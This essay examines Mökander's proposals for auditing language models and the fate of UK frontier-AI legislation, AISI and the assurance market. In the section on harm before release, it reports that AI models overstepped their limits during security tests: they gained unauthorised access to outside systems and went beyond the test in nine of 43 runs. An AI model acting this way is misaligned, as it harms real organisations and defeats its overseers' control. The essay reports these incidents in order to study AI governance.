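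A year later, in the chapter *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024), Mökander and new co-authors Curl and Kshirsagar extended the approach from text to systems that produce images, audio and code. They kept the three layers but dropped the numbered claims. They also left truthfulness out of the model audit, perhaps because a picture isn't true or false in the way an answer is. Their examples of harm are more concrete, such as fake pornographic images of real women and scam calls in a relative's voice. They also ask a more modest question, which is how to audit these systems well if policymakers and companies want to.

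The most important addition is a 2024 warning from Mökander and colleagues that any fixed auditing procedure may become obsolete as systems grow more autonomous, complex and adaptable, because it is hard to predict how such systems will fail.

### Models that others keep retraining

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Suppose an auditor finds before release that such a model refuses dangerous requests. A month later, hundreds of altered copies may be online, some without that safeguard. The audit is still accurate for the original, but it provides little information about the copies.

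In October 2026, UK AISI reported this weakness in open-weight protein-design models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked well at first, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. These are not language models, but auditors face the same difficulty with them.

Mökander and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that constant retraining makes it unclear when and where to require an audit. They added that governance audits make sense only while few organisations can train and distribute LLMs. These problems affect application audits least, because the auditor tests the finished product and doesn't need to know the model's history. One could also require a new model audit after any major retraining, much as the EU requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This would work for identifiable companies, but not for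 someone who alters a model at home and uploads it anonymously.

### Harm before release

The three-layered approach places model audits before release and continuous monitoring of finished products after it. In 2026, some of the harm occurred before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. One involved an early version of a model. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also included a model that the company had only used internally. Application auditors would not have been monitoring these uses because there was no application.

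AISI also had an incident, this time as the outside tester. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. An independent model audit can therefore create risks itself, a possibility the 2023 paper doesn't consider.

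The governance audit is the layer that could have helped, since it should cover safeguards on high-risk projects. An auditor could have asked whether the test systems were really cut off from the internet, and who would notice if they were not. But an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a faulty set-up that appears between visits. Mökander and colleagues reserve continuous monitoring for products, but it needs to start inside the laboratories of the developer and outside testers.

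Anthropic's account also offers some small evidence that outside scrutiny is useful. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the four cases. While collecting material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of records, which included the fourth case, by then seven months old.

METR now wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. This would connect an incident to the model and the organisation behind it, as the three-layered approach is meant to do. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

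### Later proposals for auditing the leading developers

The outside checks in the EU's 2025 code of practice mainly test models. The fullest proposal to check the companies as well came in January 2026, before most of these incidents came to light. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a leading developer as a whole, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They point out that a model can do harm without being released.

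They also propose four levels of assurance, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which matches current best practice, the auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and looks at risks across the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A scale like this would have made METR's report easier to judge by showing readers how much depended on material that OpenAI had selected.

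Brundage and colleagues agree with Mökander on outside auditors, confidential access and continuous monitoring, and are more specific about each. Under their proposal, audit findings would lapse when the conditions they were based on changed, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and there would be a waiting period for anyone moving in either direction between auditing a company and working for it. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A body modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

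In other respects the proposal is narrower than the three-layered approach. It covers only the most capable models, largely leaves out open-weight ones, and excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. The LLM in the hiring example might get a thorough audit while the hiring tool got none. Brundage and colleagues accept that such products need their own checks and regard their proposal as one part of a layered system. Several of the 48 named authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from greater demand for audits. No trial has yet shown that developers audited under either their proposal or Mökander's cause less harm.

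## His proposals for UK AI policy

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. It relies on existing regulators, so the medicines agency oversees AI in medical devices and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees AI that uses personal data. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised to add binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, which the government calls frontier AI. Mökander was by then at the Tony Blair Institute, which published *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) that September. In it, he and five others gave advice on the bill that ministers were drafting.

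His co-authors were Helen Margetts, Robert Trager and Keegan McBride of Oxford University, Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student and former government adviser, and Marie Teo of the institute. Nine more people contributed, including staff of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the data company Scale AI, all of which had an interest in what the bill would require. According to an editor's note, co-authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so some recommendations may not reflect Mökander's own view. In the press release *Leading AI figures share recommendations ahead of 'AI Bill'* (2024), Mökander himself called the planned bill "a good first step" and asked for a wider strategy to improve transparency and accountability throughout AI supply chains.

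### A narrow bill and a wider strategy

Press reports suggested that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI, the government's testing institute, into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run day to day. Sixteen companies had made the commitments at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. They had promised to assess the risks of their models, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and set out what they would do if they could not.

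Mökander and his co-authors supported a bill of this kind, although they thought that the frontier models of 2024 posed only limited risks to public safety. They were more worried about future models, because companies were spending billions on more capable systems and the government lacked the tools to identify and manage the dangers. They argued that the duties should fall only on well-funded developers but should include monitoring and incident reporting after release, because much of the danger depends on who uses a model and for what.

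Such a bill would do little for a job applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejects. The co-authors therefore wanted ministers to publish a timetable for other legislation with the bill, and to give existing regulators more money, expertise and powers. Some areas, such as educational technology, had no regulator. They also objected to the name "AI bill", because it suggested that Parliament was dealing with the whole subject.

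The government had set aside £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI. A committee of MPs had already criticised the smaller sum. According to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the MPs calculated that an equal share for each of 14 regulators would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK. The comparison with AISI is a little unfair, since the £10 million came on top of the regulators' ordinary budgets. But these regulators oversee most of the places where people encounter AI, including banks and hospitals.

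### A technical institute that is not a regulator

The co-authors firmly opposed making AISI a regulator. Developers were voluntarily letting it examine their models, and the co-authors expected it to lose that trust if it could also punish developers. They compared AISI with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is respected for its technical expertise and has no regulatory role.

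They also wanted AISI to have its own legal basis, with limited political control. As a warning, they cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that never gained its promised independence and, in their view, became less effective as a result. They advised against presenting AISI's work solely as a national security matter.

Mökander and his co-authors also think AISI should concentrate on working out which tests are worth running, rather than run every test itself. In their view, the companies that develop or deploy AI are responsible for its safety, and could meet that responsibility by hiring independent assurance firms. The government could help such firms get started with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it.

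| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and safety standards | AISI |
| Testing models and assessing developers' safety practices | Developers, perhaps through assurance firms; AISI where this helps its research |
| Monitoring whether developers comply, and publishing the results | AISI |
| Setting thresholds and other technical details | Government departments and regulators, with expert advice |
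| Penalising developers | Existing regulators; possibly ministers for a time, and a new regulator later |
| Dealing with harm in a particular field, such as health | The regulator for that field |

A market in assurance raises again the question of who pays the auditor. Mökander and his co-authors propose no safeguard like the random assignment and central fund in the Indian pollution study he cited in 2023.

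### Keeping thresholds out of the Act

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations during training. A 2023 US executive order used 10<sup>26</sup>, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100 million. These thresholds are easy to check but only roughly indicate danger. If a model costs $150 million to train and a better method halves the cost a year later, an equally capable model would then cost $75 million and fall below the $100 million threshold. A small model trained specifically for harmful tasks might not reach any of the three thresholds.

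The co-authors recommended that Parliament set out the aims of the law and leave the thresholds to departments and regulators, which could combine several measures and update them. Events soon supported this advice. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 later the same month, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. If Parliament had copied either threshold into an Act to stay in line with the Americans, it would have needed another Act to change it. The drawback is that a company wanting a higher threshold would only have to persuade a department, which would attract less public debate than changing the law.

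### Who would enforce the duties

If AISI cannot punish a developer and no other body clearly has the job, a developer can break a binding rule with few consequences. The co-authors concede that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. Unlike them, ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed making AISI an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models.

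Mökander and his co-authors reply that enforcement should first fall to existing regulators, whose responsibilities Parliament could clarify or expand. A new regulator may eventually be needed but would take years to set up. In the meantime, ministers could receive powers to penalise companies based on evidence from AISI, with safeguards against political misuse. The co-authors doubt that fines would change much and point out that the UK could not by itself block a model's worldwide release, but it could withhold government contracts or access to resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data.

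There is a good case for separating the people who study models from the people who issue penalties, but that requires two bodies, and the co-authors were definite about only one. The separation is also weaker than it looks, because if a minister can fine a company based on AISI's findings, the company has much the same reason to be guarded with AISI as with a regulator.

One sentence in their chapter on enforcement gives the absence of similar rules in the United States as a reason not to regulate models yet, and to concentrate on how people use them. This seems inconsistent with the co-authors' support elsewhere for binding duties on model developers. The work had six authors and nine contributors, so members of the group may have held different opinions.

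### Mandatory audits become one option

Auditing is a smaller part of this advice than of Mökander's earlier work. The co-authors cite his 2023 article on language models when they recommend better tools for evaluating governance, models and applications. They agree with the article that findings at each level should inform work at the others.

The 2023 article proposed making governance and model audits compulsory for developers, but in 2024 mandatory audits were one of several possible measures, alongside whistleblower protection, rewards for reporting security flaws, and regular public statements by companies on how well their safety practices work.

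It is unclear whether Mökander had changed his mind or the group could not agree. The co-authors thought methods for testing frontier models were too immature to write into law, which may explain their caution. In 2023, however, Mökander and colleagues had treated the lack of standards as a reason for auditors to look beyond compliance rather than wait.

### Developers in other countries

Most frontier developers are outside the UK, so a rule that only delays a model's release in Britain does little for safety. The position paper therefore proposed mutual recognition. The UK would not repeat tests for public safety risks if they had already been done by another country that had signed the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations on AI safety. Developers would also have to reveal their secrets to fewer governments.

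Mökander was the third of seven authors on *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, which developed this idea that December. In it, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) reported the conclusions of a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They recommended that the UK rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. For example, the UK might accept an American regulator's approval of a model, but step in if the model turned out to help attackers shut down British hospitals. The law would apply to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK.

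The experts also hoped for a "London effect", in which foreign companies adopt British rules more widely because other countries copy them or because one set of practices is simpler to run. They suggested offering free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage developers of open-weight models to take part, since a regulator can't easily hold these developers responsible for what others do with their work.

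Mutual recognition works only if another country has a regulator whose approval is worth accepting, and Caputo and colleagues concede that no state can create such a system alone. They also suggest that regulating frontier models would let other companies use them "without worrying about safety risks". This claim is too strong and conflicts with the reasoning behind Mökander's three-layered approach, in which a sound model can still become part of a harmful product.

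### What became of the bill

The position paper suggested early 2025 as the ideal time to introduce the bill. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, ministers agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation. They promised to consult on binding rules soon and to give AISI a statutory footing. But in June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright (Tech Monitor, *UK defers AI regulation bill*). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for legislation, included no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

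Mökander and his co-authors had warned against rushing the bill and asked for a comprehensive strategy. The government did not rush, but it produced neither the narrow bill nor the wider programme of laws. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers some powers to regulate AI safety, particularly over illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

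The security incidents of summer 2026 brought the question back. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government then proposed a new clause for the bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

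Parliamentary committees wanted more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" and for regulation of the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a model's release.

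On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that a British law could restrict access to technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is compatible with the clause proposed in October, because a government may want the power to test a model without requiring every developer to submit to testing. His argument resembles the position paper's warning about the UK's limited bargaining power, but Mökander and his co-authors offered that warning as advice on designing binding rules, while Reynolds was arguing against a law.

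AISI's position only partly matches what they recommended. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025, a name closer to the security framing they had cautioned against. It is still not a regulator, and it still obtains models; Narayan's department announced in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation. That is some evidence for their argument about trust. But the bill that would have made AISI independent never came, and the business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

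### A profession of AI auditors

The recommendation to build a market for assurance fared better. In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* valued the British market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and predicted that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed the barriers to using AI. The size of the current market is hard to judge because the roadmap counts more than 524 companies in one place and 161 UK-based assurance firms in another. Firms that provide independent checks make up only a small part of the market.

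Officials considered three ways to raise the quality of these checks. They could certify or register individual practitioners, certify particular procedures such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. They decided to start with individuals because technical standards for procedures and firms are still developing, and certifying a procedure too early might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certifying procedures can also be slow. A comparable scheme for cybersecurity products takes six months to a year on average.

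In its first year, a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations was to work on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills practitioners need, and a list of the information they require from customers. Auditing might become the first specialism with its own professional certificate, because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. It also found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategic skills, while technology auditors need deeper technical knowledge. This fits Mökander's distinction between governance and technology audits, and suggests that few people will be able to do both well.

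The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Lack of access to systems is harder to fix with money. Assurance firms reported that customers often withheld information, either to protect trade secrets or because they did not understand the risks of their own systems. AstraZeneca's auditors had a similar problem with software the company had bought from others. The roadmap proposes guidelines on what companies should share, but leaves open how the government might get companies to follow them. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have also tried secure computing environments for evaluating models.

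These measures may produce better auditors, but they do not require companies to hire them. Officials admit that the incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. The compulsory audits Mökander proposed in 2023 would create demand, but they would also expose the shortage of qualified people that the roadmap describes.

### Public trust and sovereignty

Mökander's later policy work focuses more on how countries can benefit from AI than on auditing. When he appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in March 2025, most of the questions concerned finance, talent and university spin-outs. He told the peers that governing technology well does not conflict with adopting it quickly, because safeguards create the trust that adoption needs. He compared AI with nuclear energy, which a country can benefit from only if it is sufficiently secure.

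In a 2025 poll by the Tony Blair Institute, 38% of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. The poll is consistent with Mökander's view that distrust could hold back adoption, but it is not evidence that audits would reduce distrust.

Mökander also told the committee that the UK would create wealth from AI mainly by applying it in fields such as finance, healthcare and energy, rather than by training its own large models. If he is right, audits of finished products matter especially to Britain. The narrow frontier bill would have dealt mostly with models. The wider strategy was meant to cover their uses, but ministers have done less about it than about any other part of the 2024 advice.

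He developed the economic argument with four colleagues in the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, first published on 19 January 2026. They argue that sovereignty in AI means having real choices rather than making everything at home. The United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, so most countries cannot be self-sufficient. They say a government should decide which systems it must control, where it can influence others through regulation and purchasing, and where it can safely depend on foreign suppliers. A health service, for example, might keep patient records and essential systems under national control while using an American model for less sensitive work.

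Mökander and his co-authors advise governments to negotiate multi-year agreements with frontier developers, covering prices, guaranteed computing power, emergency access and audit rights. A large customer could use such an agreement to obtain scrutiny that no law yet requires. But they do not specify what the auditors could inspect or who would see the results. A small country that badly needs the technology is also in a poor position to insist on audit rights.

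The institute's funding is also relevant to its advice to buy from large technology companies. Its largest donor is Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments. In 2025 journalists at Lighthouse Reports argued that his money had drawn the institute towards promoting Oracle's interests. The institute denies this and says it is intellectually independent. Mökander developed his main proposals for auditing at Oxford, so the criticism applies more to the institute's policy papers, especially where they recommend long contracts for computing power.
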